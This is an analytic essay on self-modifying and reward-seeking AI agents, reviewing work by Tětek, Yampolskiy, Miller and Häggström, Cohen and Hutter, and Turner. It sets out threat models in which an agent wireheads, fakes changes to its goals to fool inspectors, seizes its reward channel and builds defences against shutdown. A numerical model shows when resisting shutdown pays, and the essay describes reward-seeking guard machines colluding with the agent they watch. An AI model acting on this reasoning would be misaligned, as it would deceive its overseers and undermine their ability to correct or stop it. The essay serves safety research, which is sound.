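Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) give the formal result closest to Yampolskiy's worry in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They kept the model used by Everitt and colleagues but let the agent make mistakes. The agent may choose somewhat worse actions than the best available, or it may choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or too little patience.

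An agent of the first kind is an ε-optimiser, meaning that its expected total is at most ε below the best possible. Tětek and colleagues prove that if this holds at the start, the expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as:

min(ε/γ^(t − 1), 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is the maximum total, since an agent can't lose more than that. The first term follows from discounting. A loss of 1 that begins at step t counts as a loss of γ^(t − 1) when measured from the start. The agent may lose up to ε measured from the start, so it may lose up to ε/γ^(t − 1) measured from step t. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, which is 1 per cent of the maximum total, the limit grows as follows.

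| Step | Largest expected loss from that step on, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10.00 |

The paper uses an imagined world with two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, to show that an agent can come close to this limit. At every step the agent replaces its policy with the next in a series. With these values of γ and ε, the first 44 policies take the good action and all the later ones take the bad one, so the agent gets nothing from step 45 on. At the start, this plan is worth 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097, less than the best plan, which is within the permitted error.

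This doesn't show that self-modification is always the cause of the loss, because a fixed policy that took the good action 44 times and the bad one ever after would lose just as much. Tětek and colleagues' contrast with agents that can't change themselves therefore also depends on assuming that a fixed policy makes only small errors in every situation, including at step 45. They do identify a real problem, since self-modification may replace a policy that has this guarantee with one that doesn't.

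Errors in what the agent knows don't build up in this way, provided it always finds the best action by its own lights. If its utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). An error of 0.01 with γ at 0.9 therefore costs at most 0.2 out of 10. The factor of 2 is there because the agent may overrate a bad plan and underrate a good one by the same amount. If its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by at most ε, the limit is:

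2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

For the same numbers, this is about 1.65. Both limits stay the same from step 1 to step 1,000, because a perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong goal protects that goal from getting worse.

Yampolskiy's machine misjudges what a change will do to itself. An agent that misjudges one of its own successors is making an error of choice in this model, where wrong beliefs concern only the environment. Errors of choice can grow, unlike the losses of agents with wrong beliefs, so to that extent the theorem supports him. But it describes the worst case and gives no probability of failure, whereas he claims that failure is practically certain. Tětek and colleagues say that their results don't imply that every such agent will do this badly. They also assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody can correct it.

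When ε is zero, their theorem reduces to the one by Everitt and colleagues, except that theirs is stated to hold only "almost surely", meaning that any exceptions have a total probability of zero. Both papers assume that the agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, which seems to rule out such exceptions at any finite step.

### How far ahead the agent looks

Yampolskiy's second objection is that the value of a change depends on the agent's time horizon. He says a perfectly rational agent would have to check the results of each change at an infinite number of future moments. With ordinary discounting, it needs to check far fewer. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, what happens after the first 100 steps can alter the total by at most 0.9^100 × 10, or about 0.0003. The agent can ignore those later steps unless two plans are almost equally good.

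Tětek and colleagues note that the theorem for realistic agents holds for any time horizon or discount rate. A patient chess machine might spend a month rewriting its search program, while an impatient one would rather play. Both judge the rewrite by the wins they value now, and neither has reason to replace winning with an easier goal.

Yampolskiy has a stronger case when he mentions that people discount the future hyperbolically, which makes their preferences inconsistent over time. Suppose a machine divides the value of a win by one plus the number of days it has to wait. Ten wins in 30 days are worth 10/31, or 0.32, today, and fifteen wins in 31 days are worth 15/32, or 0.47, so it prefers to wait for the fifteen. But on the thirtieth day, the ten wins are worth 10 and the fifteen are worth 7.5, so it will take the ten. The machine can predict this, so its present utility function gives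 it a reason to change how its later one discounts time. It makes this change to win more games, so it isn't hacking itself for counterfeit utility.

An agent with consistent preferences can still disappoint its owner by being too impatient. If the machine's γ is 0.9, it values winning the first seven games and losing the rest at 5.2, and losing the first seven and winning the rest at 4.8, so it prefers the first plan. An owner whose γ is 0.99 values the same plans at 6.8 and 93.2. The machine would accept an upgrade that guaranteed seven wins and then destroyed it, if the alternative were seven losses followed by endless wins. Tětek and colleagues also give a limit for this kind of loss. The limit doesn't grow over time and applies whether or not the agent can modify itself, but it can be most of the total from the beginning.

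### A goal of fulfilling goals

In his third objection, Yampolskiy suggests an agent that fully understands its own design will realise that its "overall meta-goal is to pursue goal fulfilment in general". It could then adopt an easier goal, fulfil it and still have done what it exists to do.

This confuses a description of the agent with something the agent wants. The chess machine pursues whatever goal it has, but its utility function counts only games won. Gandhi may understand that people generally try to get what they want, but that doesn't give him a reason to take a pill that would make him want something easier. Learning why one has a goal is also different from acquiring a new one. People can learn that evolution gave them an appetite for sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, without coming to care about their ancestors' survival.

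An agent with the meta-goal would be a hedonistic agent, which values satisfying whatever utility function it has at the time. The objection is therefore sound for hedonistic agents, but when applied to realistic ones it assumes what it needs to prove. It may still matter in practice, because a designer could build a hedonistic agent by mistake. Mathematically, scoring the next step by the present utility function differs from scoring it by the next one only in whether a subscript is t or t + 1. Everitt and colleagues warn that designers who neglect self-modification are likely to build either hedonistic or ignorant agents.

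An agent might also learn something like Yampolskiy's meta-goal from experience. Herd, Read and colleagues suggest in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that people have done so. People have found many new pleasures rewarding, so the idea of a new source of pleasure has become attractive in itself. Someone who has never used a wireheading machine may therefore want one, even judging by their current values. Such an agent already values new rewards, so its present utility function may favour the hack without the agent having to reason from its design to a meta-goal.

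Herd and colleagues also doubt that it would be practical for a capable agent to judge every option by its present goals, because it would have to predict how the world would turn out under each option and then score the result. People seem to do this for only some of their decisions. For the rest, they rely on what has worked before in similar situations, which takes far less calculation. A machine that made full predictions even when deciding what to think about next might be too slow to compete with one that used shortcuts. Herd and colleagues suggest that the machine could use shortcuts to choose its thoughts but make full predictions before it acts, especially before it changes its own motivation. They conclude that preventing an agent from hacking its motivation seems possible in principle but may be prohibitively difficult in practice.

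### Goals that drift

The agents discussed so far chose to change themselves, but Herd and colleagues describe two ways ordinary learning can change an agent's goals without such a choice. In motivation drift, the agent comes to value new things. People learn to like mushrooms, switch political parties and pursue money for its own sake, because whatever regularly leads to a reward tends to become rewarding too. In representation drift, the agent's values stay the same but its understanding of them changes. Someone who wants to protect pets, for example, may decide that cows are pets. De Blanc's ontological crisis is an extreme case of representation drift.

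The theorem for realistic agents doesn't cover motivation drift, because it assumes the utility function changes only when the agent chooses a new one. A realistic agent that noticed its values drifting would have a reason to stop the drift, just as it would want to stop its designers from updating its goals. But it may not notice, since each change could be tiny and look like ordinary learning.

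Designers can stop motivation drift by fixing the agent's goals in its code, but this tends to worsen the other kind of drift, in which the agent learns more about the world and may come to interpret those goals in unexpected ways. For example, a machine with a fixed goal of making people happy might begin by helping them in conventional ways and later decide that it could do better by forcing heroin on them. Herd and colleagues think people are partly protected against such shifts because their subgoals acquire a value of their own. They mention a Christian who helps the poor in order to follow God's word and reach heaven. If this person loses their faith, they may keep helping the poor and find a new reason to do so. Similarly, a chess machine that learned as people do might keep studying openings after it had stopped caring whether it won.

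## An agent that changes its goals to bargain better

The chess machine keeps its utility function because it would win fewer games with a new one and gain nothing in return. But a machine could benefit from a new function if other agents could see it. People choose business partners partly by what they think those partners want, and they would probably judge a machine the same way. Omohundro suggested in 2008 that a machine might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to an opponent to deter an attack. Bostrom added that a machine might miss good deals if nobody trusted it, so it might adopt keeping its word as a final goal.

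Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) developed these remarks into a long list of cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. They argue that a rational artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to lead to better outcomes by its current function. This will probably happen only if the machine cares how other agents treat it and those agents can observe at least part of its utility function.

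### The paperclip maximiser's story

Miller and colleagues begin with a story about a machine that values only the number of paperclips in the universe. It makes itself more intelligent so that it can produce more of them, and its programmers start to fear that it will turn them into paperclips. When they ask what it can do to reassure them, the machine considers promising to look after their welfare. But it would have no reason to keep the promise once they could no longer switch it off, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

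The agent later extends its concern to the rest of humanity, makes its code easier to read and assigns itself an enormous penalty for giving in to blackmail. By the time it could turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It then spreads through space and meets thousands of rivals. Competition forces them all towards nearly the same utility function, one suited to surviving among the others, and paperclips keep only a small share of the weight in its own.

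In the paper's published peer reviews, one reviewer asked why the programmers' aims could not remain an instrumental goal. The story suggests that an instrumental goal would not last. At first the machine pleases the programmers only to avoid being switched off, and pleasing them would lose its value once they could no longer switch it off. The machine makes pleasing them a terminal goal so that the goal will outlast its original purpose.

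### A promise that Alice can believe

Miller and colleagues describe a game in which Alice can play Nice or Mean, and the machine promises to reward her for playing Nice. They give no figures, so the ones below are invented.

| What happens | Paperclips for the machine | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Nice and the machine rewards her | 6 | 3 |
| Alice plays Nice and the machine breaks its promise | 10 | −1 |
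| Alice plays Mean | 0 | 0 |

If the machine values only paperclips, it will break its promise once Alice has played Nice, because breaking it yields 10 paperclips and keeping it yields 6. Alice can work this out, so she plays Mean and the machine gets nothing. Now suppose the machine rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 5 paperclips, and lets Alice inspect the result. Breaking the promise is now worth 5 and keeping it is worth 6, so the machine will keep it. Alice therefore plays Nice, and the machine gets 6 paperclips. Making the change is worth 6 by the machine's original utility function, and not making it is worth 0.

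A machine that deals with the same people repeatedly might keep its promises to protect its reputation. Miller and colleagues doubt that this is always enough. The machine may gain more from a single betrayal than its reputation is worth. If it can rewrite itself, it could also cheat once and then win back trust by giving itself a conscience, so its reputation is a weaker guarantee than a person's.

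Threats work in a similar way. Suppose the machine threatens to punish Alice if she plays Mean, and the punishment would reduce her payoff by more than 1 and use up 3 of the machine's paperclips. A machine that values only paperclips won't give up 3 of them to punish Alice after she has played Mean, so she ignores the threat. If the machine comes to value revenge enough to carry out the threat, it gets 10 paperclips when the threat works and loses 3 when it doesn't. The change is worth making if the threat works more than 3/13 (about 23 per cent) of the time.

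### Other bargains

In another example, two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that changes its goals so that it would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents get nothing from each other. If two ordinary agents split the money equally, the change raises an agent's average payoff only while fewer than 60 per cent of opponents have made it too. At exactly 60 per cent, both kinds of agent average $32.

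Being unable to lie can also be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one and, if unsure, only raids the fields around it. A machine that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so its silence reveals a weak castle. If destruction of the castle is a loss of 10 and a raid is a loss of 3, the honest machine loses 5 on average. A known liar loses only 3, because its claims leave the attacker unsure.

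A machine could also publicly give itself a strong dislike of paying blackmailers, so that nobody would bother to threaten it. But blackmail is hard to define. A café that refuses to serve a coffee until the customer pays is also making a demand, and a machine with too broad a definition couldn't buy anything.

In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies. It changes its utility function so that green paperclips cause it terrible harm, and lets the enemies see this. They then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips.

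### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could care only about paperclips. Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the thesis. Under the weak version, almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in at least one environment, while under the strong version, almost any pairing is possible in every environment. They accept the weak version but reject the strong one, because a sufficiently intelligent machine surrounded by powerful neighbours may stop caring only about paperclips.

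Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* uses "strong" for a different claim, that building an agent to pursue a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it. The game with Alice doesn't refute this, because the machine in the game does maximise paperclips until it finds a reason to change its goal.

The paper's strong version is also hard to attribute to Bostrom, who listed cases in which an agent would change its final goals to influence others. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their examples could count against goal preservation instead, but they chose orthogonality because the machine's decision to change usually depends on its intelligence. Goal preservation seems the better target, because in Alice's game any machine intelligent enough to follow the argument makes the change. Above that level of intelligence, the result depends on the payoffs and on what Alice can see.

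The first draft was titled *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. A reviewer worried that readers would cite the paper as evidence that intelligent machines are safe. If machines merge their goals by bargaining, the result will reflect the goals they started with, so humanity will have no representative in the bargaining if its only machine wants paperclips. In response to the reviewer, the authors added "Strong" to the title and a sentence to the abstract denying that the analysis weakens the case for AI risk.

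*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a different argument against orthogonality. It argues that evolved intelligence can't be separated from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be true of animals, but it doesn't show that a machine built in some other way must have similar values. Miller and colleagues don't need intelligence and values to be linked at the start, because in their argument other agents put pressure on the machine's goal later.

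They expect the strongest pressure where many machines compete for scarce resources, have the same technology, can't agree to limit the competition, and die if they fall slightly behind. Suppose each machine gives a share p of its utility function's weight to influencing others, and machines with a higher p obtain more resources. Any machine that keeps p lower than its competitors do will die, so p approaches 1. The goal of survival, which was once useful for making paperclips, then almost completely replaces the goal of making them.

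A reviewer pointed out that machines with the same utility function should be able to cooperate, which would end the competition that made them alike. Miller and colleagues replied in the final version that this depends on the goal. Two machines whose shared goal is more paperclips can work together, but two that each aim to preserve themselves may still fight. Miller and colleagues also say the machines might not converge at all. This could happen as it does in the $100 game, where demanding $80 stops being profitable once too many others do it.

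Miller and colleagues argue that if a machine abandons paperclips to increase a number in its memory, its designers were wrong about its goal, which was the number all along. They therefore don't count wireheading as another reason to change goals. Surprisingly, Yampolskiy shares this position, though in 2014 he doubted the argument that rational machines would refuse to wirehead. The claim is hard to test, because any machine that hacks itself can be said never to have had the goal it abandoned. It also doesn't cover a machine that changes its goal by mistake.

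### Committing without new values

Another reviewer asked why the machine doesn't keep its utility function and only change its behaviour. The reviewer argued that if the new behaviour gets more paperclips, a paperclip maximiser should choose it anyway. The reply was an example in which a villain with a brain scanner and a gun will shoot the victim unless the victim's utility function changes. A change in behaviour alone won't satisfy him, so the best plan by the old utility function includes replacing it. The reviewer accepted the example but doubted that it supports a general claim.

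In Alice's game, the machine could make its promise credible without changing its values. For example, it could leave a deposit worth more than 4 paperclips with a third party and forfeit it if it broke the promise. Keeping the promise would then leave it better off, even though it still valued only paperclips. Changing values is most useful when the parties can't arrange a deposit or a contract, for instance because nobody is powerful enough to enforce one.

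The machine could also change how it makes decisions. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the rule it would have chosen before learning how events turned out. In Alice's game, the machine gets 6 paperclips if its rule is to reward her, but none if its rule is to cheat her, because she predicts it. An updateless machine therefore keeps its promise without caring about promises for their own sake. The reviewer who raised this thought it might undermine the whole argument, since machines would probably rather decide this way than give up their goals. Miller and colleagues replied only that they had left it out. This is the most serious gap in the paper, though Alice would still have to verify how the machine decides, which may be no easier than verifying what it values.

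*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes a harder case. A more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser and reads its code. The captor promises to create and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the captive adopts its goal, and threatens to smash the captive and destroy every paperclip it finds if the captive refuses. The captive adopts the goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

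Häggström notes that this threat seems not to work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, which is related to updateless decision theory. Such an agent can refuse threats as a policy, which gives others less reason to make them. But the captor could drop the threat and offer the heap of paperclips instead. The captive should accept if it could never make that many by itself. If the captor insists on a real change of goal, the captive has to change its goal to get the heap.

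An outsider can therefore change a machine's utility function without touching its code, by making the right offer. A machine that makes its goals readable to win trust also makes this easier, because the captor can demand a new goal only if it can check that the machine has obeyed. Häggström thinks such changes will be rare outside special situations involving other agents. The 2020 paper put more emphasis on how many of these situations there could be.

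### Checking the change

Miller and colleagues suggest that a machine could reveal its utility function by showing others its code, or by submitting the code to a program that discloses only the utility function. Its behaviour would also reveal some of its goals, and hiding them would require it to act against its own interests. A reviewer objected that a machine able to rewrite itself might have a different utility function by the time it acts. Miller and colleagues replied that others could partly predict later changes, because the machine would make those changes to influence them.

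With the payoffs in the table, Alice should play Nice if she thinks the change is more than 25 per cent likely to be real. But the machine gets 10 paperclips by fooling her and only 6 by keeping its word. If it gets nothing when she catches it, faking is the better choice whenever her check catches fewer than 40 per cent of fakes. Alice would then know that every such machine had a reason to fake, so she should trust none of them, and even a real change would be useless.

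In the story, the paperclip maximiser considered misleading its programmers but thought they would probably catch it. This detail was added after a reviewer asked why it doesn't just mislead them. The machine was judging its abilities at the time, and a more intelligent one might be better at faking. Unless its inspectors had improved as well, it might keep its original goal.

### What later selves would do

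After Alice has played Nice, the machine doesn't restore its old utility function and keep all 10 paperclips, because it judges that plan by the new function, which subtracts 5 for a broken promise. Its incentive to preserve its goals was outweighed once, and now protects the new goal. This works only if the penalty also applies to promises broken after the machine has deleted the penalty. Otherwise, the machine could delete the penalty first and then cheat.

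The earlier machine could avoid this problem by hiding a virus that restores its old goal after a certain time. The changed machine would not want to go back to wanting only paperclips. In the story, it uses considerable computing power to search itself for such a virus, and briefly considers suicide to make sure it never changes back. Miller and colleagues expect many machines to take such precautions, whatever their goals. Changing goals is less attractive because these precautions use up resources and because other agents will also worry about hidden viruses.

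A later self may also give up the original goal willingly. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, each adopting a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. Their combined weight on paperclips is unchanged, which a reviewer called a kind of conservation. Then a third machine, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless both adopt its goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that war would leave 100 of each object, while surrender would leave 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. With each object counting for half a point, war is worth 100 and surrender is worth 150, so both machines surrender. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although it agreed to each change because it expected the change to serve the values it had at the time.

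To prevent this, the first change could include a rule against any later change that would reduce the expected number of paperclips. The machine would then refuse to surrender. But Miller and colleagues point out that partners will trust a machine less if its old goals make it easier to abandon its new ones, so a machine that protects its original goal too well may get less from the alliance.

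## An agent that seizes control of its own reward: idle or dangerous

A machine might find it far easier to raise its own reward directly than to rewrite its goals to win allies. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach wrote half-jokingly on Twitter that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* presents the tweet as an answer to Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the universe into paperclips. In this account, the machine would foresee how difficult the job was and alter itself so that it no longer cared. The article also quotes an earlier version of the idea from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which any truly clever machine compares doing its task with getting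 out of it and picks whichever is easier.

Bach's theorem has no proof, but some people have found it reassuring. If only highly intelligent machines are dangerous, and all of them hack their reward and then stop, advanced AI would be useless but harmless.

### Why hacking might end in idleness

Suppose a company rewards a machine for making people smile and counts the smiles with cameras. The machine could get a perfect score by developing new technology, defeating everyone who objects and filling the solar system with tiny smiling faces. It could also get the same score by feeding the cameras a recording, which would be faster, easier and less likely to fail. A similar shortcut should exist for almost any catastrophic plan whose only purpose is reward, since a machine clever enough to defeat humanity ought to be able to change a number in a computer. If the reward has a maximum, conquest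 can't raise it above what the shortcut already provides.

This applies only to a reward-maximising agent. Omohundro's chess machine leaves its counter alone because it values winning games, so the theorem does not hold for every superintelligent machine. The argument also ignores that a reward-maximising agent has reason to care how long its high score will last, which is why the cleaning robot with the delusion box did better to lock its power supply. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that an agent whose reward comes from people may have an incentive to coerce or harm them, and Yampolskiy's list of scenarios includes a machine that kills people to protect its reward.

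### A box, a camera and a piece of paper

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne developed this worry into a detailed argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Their agent maximises reward but doesn't know at first what determines it. Its designers hope it will conclude that reward comes from improving the world, but Cohen and colleagues argue that it will probably reach a different conclusion.

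The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* uses a magic box as its main example. The box shows, without error, how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives the number in the camera's image as its reward. The box removes the usual difficulty of writing a good reward function, but the agent can still go wrong because the number has to reach it through a physical device.

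Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. One is that its reward equals the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model because the box is further from the agent. The other is that its reward equals the number the camera records, which he calls the proximal model. The two numbers have always been the same, so the agent can't tell which hypothesis is right by watching longer.

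The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number shown on the box or the number the camera sees by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the paper is marked 1. The agent will receive 0.6 if the reward depends on the box and 1 if it depends on the camera. The agent receives 1, so it drops the hypothesis about the box and tries to control what the camera sees.

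The designers can't arrange for the opposite result, since any reward they send has to arrive through some physical process. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people, and that "no observation can refute that".

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen explains the six assumptions behind the argument.

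1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first few attempts at each game to find out what earns points.
2. The agent plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands what information is worth. It won't test two hypotheses if one is a billion times more likely and only the next five rewards matter to it. It will test two plausible ones if the test is cheap and it has a long time to use the answer.
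3. The agent doesn't begin with a strong bias towards the hypothesis about the box. Cohen thinks this assumption fails for a program that has only ever played chess. "Winning brings reward" is a much simpler idea than one about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess games.
4. The test costs little. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to think of a cheap one.
5. An agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably gain lasting control of its reward, which in Cohen's view would mean taking over the world.
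6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in a contest that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 imply only that the agent would want to control the camera. The danger to humanity also depends on assumptions 5 and 6, because people would try to stop the agent.

Some invented figures show how strong the bias in assumption 3 would have to be. Suppose honest work earns the agent 0.7 a step, a number it writes itself earns 1, and it plans 1,000 steps ahead. If the agent tries the paper and the hypothesis about the camera is wrong, it loses one step's reward. If the hypothesis is right, it gains 0.3 a step, or 300 in all. The test is worthwhile if the agent thinks the hypothesis is at least 0.23 per cent likely. For an agent that plans only five steps ahead, the threshold is 32 per cent. If the agent that plans 1,000 steps ahead also faces a 1 per cent chance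 that somebody catches it and switches it off, its threshold rises to about 2.6 per cent.

A slight suspicion is therefore enough for a patient agent, but a preference for simple hypotheses can easily weaken it further. If the agent halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of length, as AIXI does, a hypothesis about the camera that is nine bits longer isn't worth testing over 1,000 steps. Over a million steps, 19 extra bits would rule out the test. So the argument depends heavily on Cohen's claim that an agent with a detailed model of the real world can describe the camera in few extra bits. This seems plausible for a machine that already works with cameras and computers, though nobody has measured it.

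An interviewer suggested showing the agent the paper during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need a way to tell it, such as a button. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This hypothesis is longer, but Cohen left open whether designers could make it long enough for the agent to ignore.

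Cohen and Hutter had already described a similar pair of hypotheses in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), where the reward is either the number that someone types on a keyboard or a measure of how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary rational agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to see what happens. Their pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst result that any of its plausible hypotheses predicts. It doesn't try to seize the keyboard, because one of those hypotheses is that reward tracks the operators' satisfaction, and they wouldn't be satisfied if it did. Cohen cites this design as proof that assumption 2 can fail, but he doubts that designers will build such an agent unless they set out to.

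### What it takes to keep control

Cohen's interviewers also asked why the agent wouldn't simply edit its own code, which seems much easier than conquering the world. He answered that the edit could be part of a good plan but not all of it. If the agent set a memory cell to the maximum and did nothing else, people would notice and might shut it down the next day. To get the maximum reward for a long time, it would also have to stop them from reaching the memory cell. The Conversation also lists asteroids and cosmic rays as threats, and predicts that the agent would compete with people for every joule of usable energy on Earth.

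A small model shows when this reasoning works. Suppose an agent has seized its reward and receives 1 at every step while its control lasts. At each step there is a chance q that it loses control for good, after which it receives nothing. Each future step counts g times as much as the one before. If V is the value of being in control, the agent receives 1 now and, if it keeps control, is in the same position one step later:

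V = 1 + g(1 − q)V, so V = 1/(1 − g(1 − q))

Let the discount factor g be 0.999 and the chance q of losing control at each step be 0.01. An agent that does nothing to protect itself has an expected value of about 91. Suppose it could instead take 100 steps, without reward, to build defences that reduce q to 0.0001. Once the defences are ready, control is worth about 909. This must be multiplied by 0.999^100, or 0.905, to discount for the wait, and by 0.99^100, or 0.366, for the chance of keeping control until then. The plan is therefore worth about 301, more than three times as much as idling.

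If g is 0.5, idling is worth about 2 and the defences are worth almost nothing, because a reward 100 steps away hardly counts. The table shows what happens when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Assumption | Value of idling | Value of building defences |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0.999, and defences cut the risk from 1% to 0.01% a step | 91 | 301 |
| The agent keeps receiving reward while it builds | 91 | 362 |
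| The defences only halve the risk, to 0.5% | 91 | 55 |
| Building attracts attention and raises the risk to 3% until the work is done | 91 | 39 |
| The risk is only 0.02% even if the agent idles | 833 | 806 |
| g = 0.5 | 2 | Almost 0 |

Building defences is the better plan only if the agent is patient, faces a real threat and has a good way to reduce it. The agent doesn't need to care about the distant future. With the risks in the first row, defences are better once g is above about 0.9966, and at that value a reward loses half its weight in about 200 steps. The agent does better by staying quiet if it expects its owner to leave it alone, or if it can't protect itself without alarming the owner.

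Cohen accepts something close to this last point. He doubts that his argument applies to agents only somewhat more capable than people, because people would switch off one that misbehaved but couldn't take over. An agent that couldn't yet take over might do its job properly to get the reward.

The model also casts doubt on the idea that the agent would keep strengthening its defences forever. Once q is 0.0001, its position is worth 909 out of a possible 1,000. Another 100 steps without reward would lower this to 896, even if they made the agent perfectly safe. It would keep building only if it had to give up little or no reward to do so, or if it were more patient. With g at 0.9999, the same extra work would raise the value from about 5,000 to about 9,800. Cohen assumes that the agent gives up no reward by doing the work. He points out that people dislike wasting energy, but an agent that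 only maximises reward does not, so it would accept any action that made the reward slightly safer.

In this model, the reward stays at 1 per step however many resources the agent has, so extra resources are useful only for making the reward last. The agent no longer has a reason to do the work its designers wanted, but energy, secrecy and control over people have become more valuable to it.

An agent that controls its own reward could not make itself safer by rewriting its estimate of the danger it faces. Someone who expects the agent to be idle might suggest this hack because it would make the agent feel certain of surviving without reducing the danger. But the agent would have to judge the plan by its present estimate, and by that estimate a false belief would not stop anyone from shutting it down.

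The agent in the model adds up rewards as they arrive, so an interruption lowers its total. A designer could instead build an agent to maximise one stored number. If that agent could permanently set the number to its maximum, nothing that happened later could reduce its score, and it could stop acting, provided it was sure the number would never change. If it thought there was even a small chance that someone would reset the number, it would again have a reason to guard it. Whether an agent that controls its own reward would be idle or dangerous therefore depends partly on whether it is programmed to add up rewards or to maximise a stored number, and neither the Lebowski theorem nor the story of the camera specifies which.

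Making an agent impatient seems like an easy way to make the idle outcome more likely. Cohen thinks an agent that cared only about the next hour's reward would probably be safe, but he warns that it might be able to break the clock that marks the end of the hour. Designers would then have to consider how long that would take, which may be much less time than it takes to take over the world.

### Machines that guard other machines

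Cohen argues that using other advanced machines to watch the agent wouldn't help if those machines also pursued reward. The agent could offer to build a helper that would take over and give them all the maximum reward forever, and the other machines would have no reason to refuse.

Cohen expects two equally powerful machines to cooperate in the same way. A system for deflecting comets would protect both their rewards, so they wouldn't have to fight over most resources. Designers could instead give one machine the goal of keeping the other's reward at zero. He considers this unstable, since whichever machine gained a small advantage would use it to win completely.

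This part of his case is weaker than it sounds, because a guard would have to believe the offer. As in Alice's game with the paperclip maximiser, the more powerful machine could break its promise once it had won. It might do so to save the energy used for the guards' reward and make its own slightly safer. Guards that foresaw this could do better by reporting the agent and collecting a smaller but more certain reward from people. But a very capable machine might be able to prove that the helper would do as it said.

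### Whether trained agents want reward

All of this concerns agents that choose actions by predicting reward. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that machines trained with rewards need not become agents of this kind. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward to completing its task when it can't have both.

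In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press causes the training program to strengthen the processing that preceded it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn what the button does, but if its training has only strengthened thoughts about rubbish, this knowledge gives it no motive to press the button. It can also predict that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press it again, and that it would then leave rubbish on the floor. A robot that wants tidy floors therefore refuses to press the button, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

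Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the exit from a maze is the only red object in it, training selects equally for wanting reward, wanting to reach the exit and wanting to reach red things. He also points out that evolution selected for having descendants without producing people who care mainly about having them.

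Some learning methods have been proven to eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner objects that these proofs require far more exploration than any real agent could do. If the proofs applied to people, anyone would eventually cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. He suggests keeping the button away from the robot until the robot can predict what pressing it would do.

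Turner thinks that some people value reward, and that intelligent machines may value it as a weaker, secondary aim. He agrees that AIXI would kill its users and then wirehead forever, but doubts that it resembles any machine that training will produce. In 2023 he added a note saying that his essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods. These adjust an agent's behaviour directly according to the rewards it received, without giving it a model of the world to plan with. Cohen and colleagues' agent plans with such a model, so the two sides are partly discussing different machines.

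Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world would usually earn more by aiming at reward than by aiming at the task, so training would tend to favour that kind of agent. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in another comment that this requires only small, regular differences between the reward and the task. Suppose people mark answers to 1,000 questions and reward a wrong answer instead of the right one on 20 of them. An agent that answers every question correctly earns 980 points, while one that correctly predicts what the markers will reward earns 1,000.

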